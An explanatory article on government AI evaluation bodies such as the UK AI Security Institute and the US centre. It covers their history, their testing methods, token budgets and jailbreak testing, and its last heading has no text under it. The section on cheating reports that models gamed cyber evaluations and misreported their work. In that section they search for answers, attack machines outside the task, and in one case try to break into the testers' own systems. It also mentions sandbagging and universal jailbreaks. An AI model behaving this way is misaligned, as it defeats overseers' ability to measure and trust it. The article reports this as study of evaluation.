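# Government AI evaluation bodies and why their staffing and continuity matter for industry safety testing

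## What government AI evaluation bodies are

Government AI evaluation bodies are small public organisations that test the most capable AI models and study how to test them well. They employ machine-learning researchers, engineers, and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Most have no power to stop a company from releasing a model, and they can usually test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and a centre inside the US Commerce Department that has been renamed twice in three years.

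*Developers* are the companies that train and release the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as OpenAI's o1 was in December 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was in September 2026. A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test of a model before the public can use it. The British institute (UK AISI) and the US centre ran joint pre-deployment evaluations of o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and UK AISI published accounts of both in late 2024. Other tests happen after release. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download in June 2026, and the US centre, which is part of NIST, then published an assessment of it.

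A *safeguard* is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or keeping dangerous material out of its training data. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that this kind of data filtering worked on protein-design models but might not survive further training by someone who had downloaded the model. A *voluntary agreement* is a document in which a developer offers a government access to its models without being legally required to. Microsoft's collaboration with UK AISI, which the two announced in May 2026, covers evaluations of high-risk capabilities and tests of safeguards. A *system card* is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and risks. OpenAI's card for o1 described the company's own tests and some by outside evaluators.

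### Why governments wanted their own testers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments had very few people who could tell them what such a system could do. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called the release a "Sputnik moment" in the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, from the Center for AI Safety, linked the new bodies to an old problem in technology policy called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology to govern it well, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. A public body that gathers evidence quickly can help governments learn enough sooner.

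Ministers also distrusted a system in which only the companies selling the models checked them. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* criticised developers for "marking their own homework". In 2023, companies carried out most evaluations of the most advanced models internally, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results.

Another argument for government testing was national security. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023) wrote that only governments can run national security tests, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge and could expose private organisations to legal trouble. The reasoning is easy to follow for chemical weapons, because a tester must know what would work to judge a model's instructions, and states guard that knowledge. But the argument covers less of the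 evaluation work than Donelan's "only" suggests. The American centre's remit is unclassified evaluations, and the British institute has studied models' cyber abilities with Irregular, a private security company.

Another reason was that competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival developers can tell each other about risks, and the UK government thought a public institute could pass information between them.

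The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all welcomed the British institute on the day it opened, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called government capacity to measure and monitor models critical to managing their risks. The institute could not hold up a release, so the developers risked little by praising it. They later gave it models to test, which is better evidence that they saw some use in it.

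### The British institute and the American centre

According to the OECD, the British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. The government soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the new name reflects a focus on national security and crime. The institute was originally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is now part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

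The American body belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after the president signed an executive order on AI. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. By 30 September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An order that Trump signed on 29 September probably caused this last change. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal use. The new term had no legal definition when the government adopted it. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc,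 2026) reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft one.

The 2025 changes altered the two bodies' purposes, though less than their new names suggest. The British institute's founding plan had four areas of testing: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, effects on society (including bias and harm to democracy), the strength of safeguards, and the risk that people lose control of a system. In February 2025 the government said it was dropping bias and freedom of speech, while Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements are partly true. The institute has since published studies of how chatbots inform voters and why models flatter their users, neither of which is strictly a security topic.

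The shift went further in Washington. The 2023 plan included work on algorithmic discrimination and on authenticating AI-generated content, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* includes neither. It directs the centre towards "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and adds the assessment of foreign rivals' models. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost the same text with "SI" in place of "AI", so the third name brought hardly any new duties.

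The centre is now a research unit with offices in Washington and San Francisco, and it reports directly to NIST's director. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page describes six teams, including Frontier Assessment, which works with developers on pre-deployment evaluations. The British and American bodies still test together under their new names. In July 2026 they published a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models.

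### Testing, writing standards and regulating

Suppose a new model can guide a beginner through breaking into a hospital's computer network. A tester measures how far through the attack the model gets and how easily its safeguards can be bypassed, then reports the results to the developer. A standards body publishes agreed methods for testing or securing such models, which companies may follow or ignore. A regulator can order the developer to fix the problem and fine it for refusing.

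The British institute tests AI systems and also runs a research programme. Its founding paper states that it "is not a regulator", that it will not declare any system safe, and that it is not responsible for release decisions. British regulators are separate organisations, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says they respond to AI according to how people use it in real-world settings.

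The American centre, a unit of the standards agency NIST, combines testing with some standards work. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) put standards first and mentioned providing "testing environments for researchers". The aim of running tests in-house became clear in 2024, when the department hired Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, to design and conduct them (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST is also continuing its standards work, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the gain a person gets from using AI on a task. Companies will not be legally required to follow the finished guide.

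Politicians sometimes ignore these distinctions. The US institute had no power to limit developers; it wrote voluntary guidance and tested models that companies chose to hand over. Yet when Lutnick renamed it in 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He could fairly have argued that the institute still had influence, since a developer that hears of a serious flaw shortly before a launch has a reason to wait, and a government that learns about a danger may later legislate. But those decisions rest with the company and the legislature, not the institute.

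The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is clearly a regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model against the developer's wishes, order changes and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The other national bodies

The OECD credits the British institute as the model for those in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. This gives it too much credit for the American institute, which the US government announced a day before the British one opened. The later bodies vary a good deal, and several coordinate or fund research more than they test.

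| Body | Main task | Does it test models itself? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (2024) | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | It has the legal power to, with its own staff or outside experts |
| Japan AI Safety Institute (2024) | Writes guides to safety evaluation and coordinates ministries | In part: it builds test tools and joins international test exercises |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute (2024) | Researches testing methods and safeguards from a university base | Yes, often in joint exercises with other countries |
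| South Korea AI Safety Institute (2024) | Evaluates risks and supports policy from within a state research institute | Yes |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute (2024) | Funds and carries out safety research | In part, mainly through research and joint exercises |
| France, INESIA (2025) | Coordinates existing state bodies for AI evaluation and security | Through its member bodies |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute (2025) | Supports safety research and tools at universities and other partners | Mainly through partners |
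| Australian AI Safety Institute (announced 2025) | Assesses new AI capabilities and advises government | Testing is part of its remit |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (2025) | Links Chinese research institutions and speaks for them abroad | No, but its member institutions do |

The Canadian institute and the American centre both abbreviate their names to CAISI, which has caused some confusion. The Chinese association is the least typical body in the table because it is a network of institutions, and the country's internet regulator, a separate organisation, runs the compulsory checks on public chatbots.

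Even when a government body has a remit to test AI models, in most countries the developer decides whether it can test an unreleased American model. In May 2026 the Australian institute agreed with its British counterpart to collaborate on good practice in evaluation and to share research findings. The agreement gives the Australians methods and colleagues, but not access to unreleased American models.

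An evaluation body that needs developers' consent to run tests depends mainly on skilled staff, money for testing, and enough standing in government that developers want to deal with it. How losing any of these would affect the industry became a public dispute in February 2025, when Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people and that the cuts would gut the US AI Safety Institute. Within a day, critics were arguing that closing the institute would make AI less safe without making American companies more competitive, as Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*.

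## How a government test of a new model works

A pre-deployment evaluation begins when a developer agrees to one, and the developer can act on the findings or ignore them. The government team has a short time to work out how much the model could help someone do serious harm and how well its safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had started running these tests by February 2024. Later that year, it joined the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) in testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI's April 2026 cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed much the same steps, but with harder tasks and far more computing power.

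### The agreement and the form of access

The developer decides which version of the model to hand over, when, and for how long. US AISI and UK AISI described the time they had only as "a limited period of access" before release in their reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and o1 (2024). They conceded in both reports that more time and greater resources would have supported firmer conclusions.

The most basic form of access is the interface that ordinary customers use. It shows what the public will get, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do. A model that refuses to write attack code scores zero even if it is able to write it. In June 2024 Anthropic let UK AISI test a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that the institute had only shallow access, because Anthropic had not said how much it gave.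 The post reasonably warned that users with more time and newer techniques might later draw out dangerous abilities that such a test had missed.

Government testers now get more access to models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company gave UK AISI and the US centre, by then called CAISI, two checkpoints, meaning saved copies of the model. One closely matched the version OpenAI planned to launch, and the other refused fewer cyber requests. CAISI's specialists worked with the first and used the second when the first refused a request. UK AISI can also switch off the filters that developers place around a model, and in some tests it allows access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have that too. This deeper access carries risk, since the filters were off and internet access was allowed during the institute's own security incident in July 2026.

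Testers may also get access to the model's reasoning, which many models write out before they answer or act. Developers do not always share all of it. A tester who can read it has a better chance of telling whether a model could not do a task, misunderstood it or found a way around it. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, and had to leave both out of part of its July 2026 study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

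Even with good access, testers may get a version that differs from the one released. The version of o1 that the two institutes tested lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. It also had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output. The testers adjusted their software to help the model recover from errors, and warned that a version better tuned to use tools might score higher.

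### Choosing the risks and building the tasks

The evaluation body chooses which risks to test for. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explains that the institute settled its first agenda after talking to companies and academics, and concentrated on areas where it could add most. Each evaluation covers only some risks, so a reassuring result leaves the others unassessed. The Sonnet evaluation covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 evaluation left out safeguards, which would have been hard to judge on a copy that lacked some of them. For GPT-5.5, UK AISI tested cyber abilities and cyber safeguards, while CAISI tested cyber and biology.

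Testers then need tasks that help them assess the risk. Question sets are the cheapest kind. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes chemistry and biology sets with more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with PhDs score about 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology, and models overtook the biologists in 2024. Answering questions about an experiment is different from getting a beginner through one, so the institute also runs uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who do not. In one study, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

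The standard task in cyber testing is a capture-the-flag challenge. Testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a simulated computer system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to get the flag. Each challenge tests a fairly narrow skill. Testers also use cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks where the model has to chain many steps. One of UK AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it.

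A badly built task can make a model look better or worse than it is. If the solution is already on the internet, the model may have seen it during training. Private tasks guard against this, and 32 of the 47 cyber challenges that UK AISI used in 2024 were private. Even a very able model will fail a broken task. US AISI took its 40 cyber challenges from a public collection and had to fix bugs in some of them before it could trust the results.

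### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. A language model on its own produces text, so testers build a scaffold, software that lets it act. In the 2024 tests, the scaffold ran a loop. It sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model proposed an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold ran the command in a container, an isolated software environment, then added the output to the record and repeated the loop until the model solved the task or used up its allowance.

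The testers first ran this loop on a separate set of practice tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for failures caused by the set-up, such as a confusing prompt or a broken tool. They fixed these and then ran the full evaluation. With o1, faults remained after the full run, so they went back to the practice tasks, made more repairs and ran everything again.

This work changes scores a good deal. The Trends Report describes two weeks of concentrated elicitation on one leading model, in which UK AISI rewrote the instructions and improved the tools. Success on the institute's practice set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25 per cent success rate, the improved scaffold also needed only about 13 per cent of the tokens that an unoptimised one used. (Tokens are the short pieces of text in which models read and write, and testers use them to measure computing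 effort.)

The tester decides how much elicitation to do, within the time the developer allows. Too little elicitation produces a low score that looks reassuring, and uneven elicitation makes models' scores hard to compare. In the Sonnet evaluation, the testers had tuned their scaffolds mainly to the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they warned readers not to treat the scores as a reliable comparison with OpenAI's models.

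### Scoring, and why the number of attempts matters

Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to score because the model either submits the right flag or does not. In 2024, another model usually graded open-ended answers, which are harder to score, and a person who knew the correct answers checked the grades. Experts, including staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, also read the record of what o1 had done on cyber tasks and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were.

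Testers must also decide how many attempts a model gets and whether one success is enough. The two institutes often reported "Pass@N", the share of tasks a model solves at least once in *N* attempts. Suppose a model has probability *p* of solving a task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all *N* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

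| Chance of success on one attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | over 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99% |

If a tester calls a model dangerous when it takes over a simulated network even once, the result depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt would usually avoid that label after one attempt but receive it after ten. Ten failures in a row are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a model that succeeds one time in five will fail ten straight attempts about 11 per cent of the time.

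The formula applies to each task separately, and applying it to an average can give a badly wrong answer. On US AISI's 40 cyber challenges, o1 succeeded in 35 per cent of single attempts and solved 45 per cent of the challenges when given ten attempts at each. Applying the formula to the 35 per cent average would have predicted nearly 99 per cent, because it would have treated every challenge as equally hard. o1 could solve some challenges reliably and others hardly ever, and retrying helps only with the ones in between.

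Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker can keep retrying. Someone probing a copy of a program on their own computer can try hundreds of times and use the one attempt that works, but an attack on a live network may trip an alarm on the first failure, so the single-attempt rate is more relevant there.

### The tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

UK AISI later wrote that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen since it began testing. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results for Anthropic's model. OpenAI summarized the institute's findings on GPT-5.5 in the model's system card.

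| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit per attempt, hardest single challenges | 50 million | 50 million |
| Success on expert-level challenges, average per attempt | 73% | 66.7% (± 15.9) |
| Token limit per attempt, cyber ranges | 100 million | 100 million |
| The Last Ones (company network), completed from start to finish | 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Not completed | Not completed |

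UK AISI sorts its individual challenges into four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". Mythos Preview had five runs at each. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens on the two easier levels and up to 50 million on the two harder ones. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview had a 73 per cent success rate at that level.

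GPT-5.5 solved 90.5 per cent of the expert challenges at least once in five attempts, the highest figure UK AISI had recorded. The older GPT-5.4 solved 71.4 per cent. These percentages would fit 19 and 15 solved challenges out of 21. With so few tasks, the margins of error are wide, at 12.9 points either way for GPT-5.5 and 19.8 for GPT-5.4. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on these challenges but said its lead was within the margin of error.

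The results on The Last Ones are more striking, because no model had finished it before. Mythos Preview finished it three times and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But with ten attempts each, three successes against one is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better at this range. On Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

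The institute concluded from this that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. It was slightly more cautious about GPT-5.5, saying the result "may indicate" such an ability. Neither range had active defenders, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. UK AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, and it plans to build ranges with monitoring and live response to find out.

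The finding on Cooling Tower was soon out of date. In May 2026 the institute reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, still under the same name, completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An evaluation covers only the checkpoint tested, and the developer can continue training the model afterwards.

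### How a small computing budget hides ability

Performance on both ranges was still rising when the models reached the 100-million-token limit, so even these results probably understate what the two models could do. Earlier tests had much tighter limits. In 2024, US AISI stopped o1 after 100 messages on each cyber challenge, and both institutes spent much less running the models than it would have cost to pay people to do the tasks.

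UK AISI has since measured how much such limits matter, in *More compute, more capability* (2026) and a longer technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model had ten runs at every task and could revise its answer and resubmit, but it received feedback on whether each answer was right in only five of the runs. The researchers raised the token limits to between 5 and 30 million per run, well above what is usual for such tests, and recorded how scores changed as the models used more tokens. They added existing results from UK AISI's cyber challenges and from The Last Ones.

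In cyber tests, the token budget greatly affected the results. Models solved about 8 per cent of the institute's single challenges only after using 10 million tokens or more, and no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. The institute also estimated each model's "time horizon", meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. A government that saw only the 2-hour estimate would think it had far more time to prepare.

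Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. It also hides progress, because newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones. Across the past year's models, time horizons appeared to grow about 60 per cent faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

The gain from extra tokens varies by task. McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the token limits other testers usually set with scores at their own higher limits. The extra tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 1.3 and 0.3 points on two software benchmarks and 0.3 on a medical one. The institute's blog post gives a much larger gain of about 25 per cent for software, but it measures from a baseline of 1 million tokens, and testers often allow more than that already. Extra computing seems to help most where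 a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit, and most hacking tasks allow this.

Testing at these limits is expensive. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper on predicting such results from cheaper runs, describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.75 billion tokens for one model. UK AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest that is still informative. It has also released a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise enough.

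### How cheating distorts the results

A low budget makes a model look weaker than it is, while cheating can make it look stronger. UK AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. The definition does not require intent to deceive. In July 2026 the institute published a study of unprompted cheating by five models in its cyber evaluations. A language-model monitor read the full record of each run and flagged suspicious actions.

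All five models sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, since the monitor can miss cases. They also count attempts, many of which fail. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked machines that were not part of the task or probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, and the institute thinks much of the difference in cheating rates comes from how developers train their models.

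In the most serious case, the testers had set up a task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI said it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

Even a modest cheating rate is a problem when one success in several attempts counts as a pass. If each run has a 14.1 per cent chance of including a cheating attempt, five independent runs have about a 53 per cent chance of including at least one, so someone has to check the successes. UK AISI reviews the records by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes and, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the published scores. It admits that it cannot be certain and that the extra checking slows its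 work.

Evaluators have few easy ways to detect cheating. When the institute asked models what they had done, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading their reasoning helped only somewhat. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no written reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating actions, and in 40 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised. METR, a private evaluator, found that cheating significantly affected its own evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

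### The private report and the developer's fix

The developer sees the findings before the public does. In 2024 the two institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their initial results before each model's release. The company then decides how to respond. A high score on a capability test may persuade it to add safeguards or restrict who can use the model. If testing reveals a weakness in the safeguards, the company can try to fix it right away.

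In a safeguard test, experts act as attackers and look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. When US AISI and UK AISI tried known and new jailbreaks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they routinely got past its safeguards. Since then, the useful measure has been how long an expert needs to find a jailbreak.

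The Trends Report compares two models from leading developers, released six months apart. UK AISI needed about 10 minutes of expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than 7 hours, roughly forty times as long, on the later one. A beginner would presumably need much longer. But the comparison covers only two models in one of the best-defended fields. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and it found the safeguards on other recent models, and against other kinds of request, much easier to break.

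Some of the improvement probably came from government testing. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that both bodies tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks, before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Their findings helped Anthropic strengthen the system. Repeated testing is more useful than a single test because the testers can check whether a fix works. It is hard to say how much of the rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours came from government testing, because developers were also adding new layers of monitoring and searching for weaknesses themselves.

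UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in a set OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards, but it set up the version it sent back incorrectly, so the institute could not confirm that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that these safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks verified in separate campaigns by other outside testers. That is some reassurance, but it does not show whether they would have stopped UK AISI's attack.

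### What is published, and what a test cannot show

The evaluation body and the developer each decide what to publish. techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, said UK AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, and would publish selected results without proprietary or sensitive material. The institute withheld its biology findings on both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned the two governments' tests of the model but omitted the results. By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card included scores and margins of error.

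In 2024, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* appeared four weeks after the model's release, and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* appeared 13 days after. The o1 summary also differs from the technical report behind it. In the summary, o1 solved 36 per cent of UK AISI's "apprentice" cyber challenges, against 46 per cent for the best comparison model, but in the technical report both models scored 46 per cent.

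A test that finds no dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks one. The testers may have set the budget too low, spent too little time on elicitation or chosen the wrong tasks. The model might also underperform deliberately, which testers call sandbagging. UK AISI has shown that models can sandbag when told to, but as of the Trends Report it had not found one doing so unprompted. Users will also have months to improve on the testers' methods. In late 2024, outside developers' best scaffolds raised success on a public software benchmark by almost 40 per cent over a basic scaffold.

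A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one. Mythos Preview's takeover of a simulated network showed that it was capable of this, but left open how it would fare against real defenders. For this reason, UK AISI treats its evaluations as early warnings. The joint reports of 2024 cautioned against taking the results as a sign that either model was "safe or appropriate for release".

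Because the developer decides on release, OpenAI could launch GPT-5.5 without UK AISI's confirmation that its final safeguards worked.

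## How one public tester serves competing companies

UK AISI could compare GPT-5.5 with Claude Mythos Preview because OpenAI and Anthropic had each given it access. The companies would have struggled to make the comparison themselves before release. They compete for the same customers, so neither normally gives the other an unreleased model, especially a version that refuses fewer requests, and neither benefits from telling the other where its safeguards fail.

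Each developer also picks its own tests, number of attempts and computing budget, so two companies can both report honest scores and readers still can't tell which model is more dangerous.

Good testing methods are also expensive to build but cheap to copy. UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber* describes teams that often rewrite extensive set-up code for each new benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). If a shared test environment cost £1 million and saved each of five developers £400,000, it would be worth building, because together they would save £2 million. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose £600,000, while each of its rivals would save £400,000 without paying anything. The five could split the bill, but each has a reason to let the others pay. Economists call this a public-good problem, and the usual solution is to pay through taxes. Developers still build tests for their own use,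 but they have much less reason to build tests that work equally well on everybody's models.

### One contact point and comparable tests

A public body can reduce the number of separate dealings companies have with government. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the US centre (CAISI from June 2025, CAISSI since autumn 2026) the industry's primary government contact for testing commercial AI systems. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan also gave the centre seventeen tasks, including coordination between agencies.

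By May 2026 five developers had agreements with it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new ones, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated theirs from 2024. (The official announcement later disappeared.) Suppose six federal agencies, each with its own worries about AI, want to deal with those five developers:

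| How they deal with each other | Sum | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer with every agency | 5 × 6 | 30 |
| Everyone through one contact point | 5 + 6 | 11 |

A sixth developer would add six arrangements without the contact point, but only one with it. This reduction depends on the agencies trusting the contact point. If two of the six insisted on dealing with every developer directly, the total with five developers would rise to 19. Counting arrangements also ignores differences in the work each one takes. An agreement that has to suit six agencies will probably take longer to negotiate than one that suits a single agency.

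A shared tester can also run the same tests on different companies' models, but it has to decide which parts of the test must stay the same. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, recommends always scoring answers in the same way, with the same criteria and the same graders. Prompts and settings may have to differ, because each model needs its own elicitation to show the most it can do. The tester has to judge how far to tailor them to each model, and a developer making that judgment while comparing its own model with a rival's would have a conflict of interest.

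### Shared tools and guidance

In spring 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit for testing models, so that others wouldn't have to repeat its engineering work. A researcher can use it to define a task, run it on models from several companies, score the results and keep a full log. Inspect Evals, a companion library, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

Other testers use Inspect. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial, citing features that would have taken it months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect. UK AISI, which reported both cases, also counts more than 240 contributors to the main code. It has also helped METR, Apollo and the US centre adopt its tools for sandboxing, which means running a model's code in isolation so it can't affect other systems. Switching frameworks takes work, so these adoptions are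 better evidence of usefulness than praise. But the named adopters are evaluators, and it is less clear how much the tools have saved the developers.

In June 2026 the institute also published its *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the infrastructure around the tests. It has five parts: the testing framework, the isolation of dangerous code, the connections to companies' models, the platform researchers work on, and the computing needed to run the largest open models. An organisation can copy the whole design or just one part.

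The American contribution has focused more on written guidance. The US centre has drafted best practices for automated benchmarks, and its Partnerships team works with the rest of NIST and with international standards bodies on voluntary standards. In February 2024, NIST also launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and civil-society groups, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A group that large is a reasonable place to discuss how to test models, but the separate agreements with developers matter because it is a poor place to discuss the flaws in an unreleased model.

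### A benchmark built with industry

DualChem, released on 28 October 2026, is a test that government and a company built together. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, developed it under a research agreement that the company and the US centre announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject, and its experts helped settle the scope and question categories. Scale supplied the capacity to build the test.

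The benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as designing, making and purifying molecules. All are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help an honest chemist or someone with harmful aims. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, developed the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. In *Introducing DualChem*, Sehwag (2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about 50 per cent correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 per cent. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 per cent alone and 48 per cent with a model's help.

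The results on safeguards are more worrying. Models often recognised that a question was dual-use and answered it anyway, and their ratings of the risk's severity matched the experts' only weakly. Refusing every such question would be a bad fix, since chemistry students ask them too. The result is useful to the industry because it covers so many models, whereas a developer that tested only its own model might think the problem was unique to it.

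Scale keeps the questions private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar approach in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Secrecy protects the test but makes it harder for a developer to challenge a bad question. The shared benchmark also took time, arriving twenty months after the partners announced their agreement. Scale told FedScoop it could easily build more benchmarks for other subjects, but it has a commercial interest in doing so, and one benchmark is limited evidence that it can.

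### Passing on weaknesses

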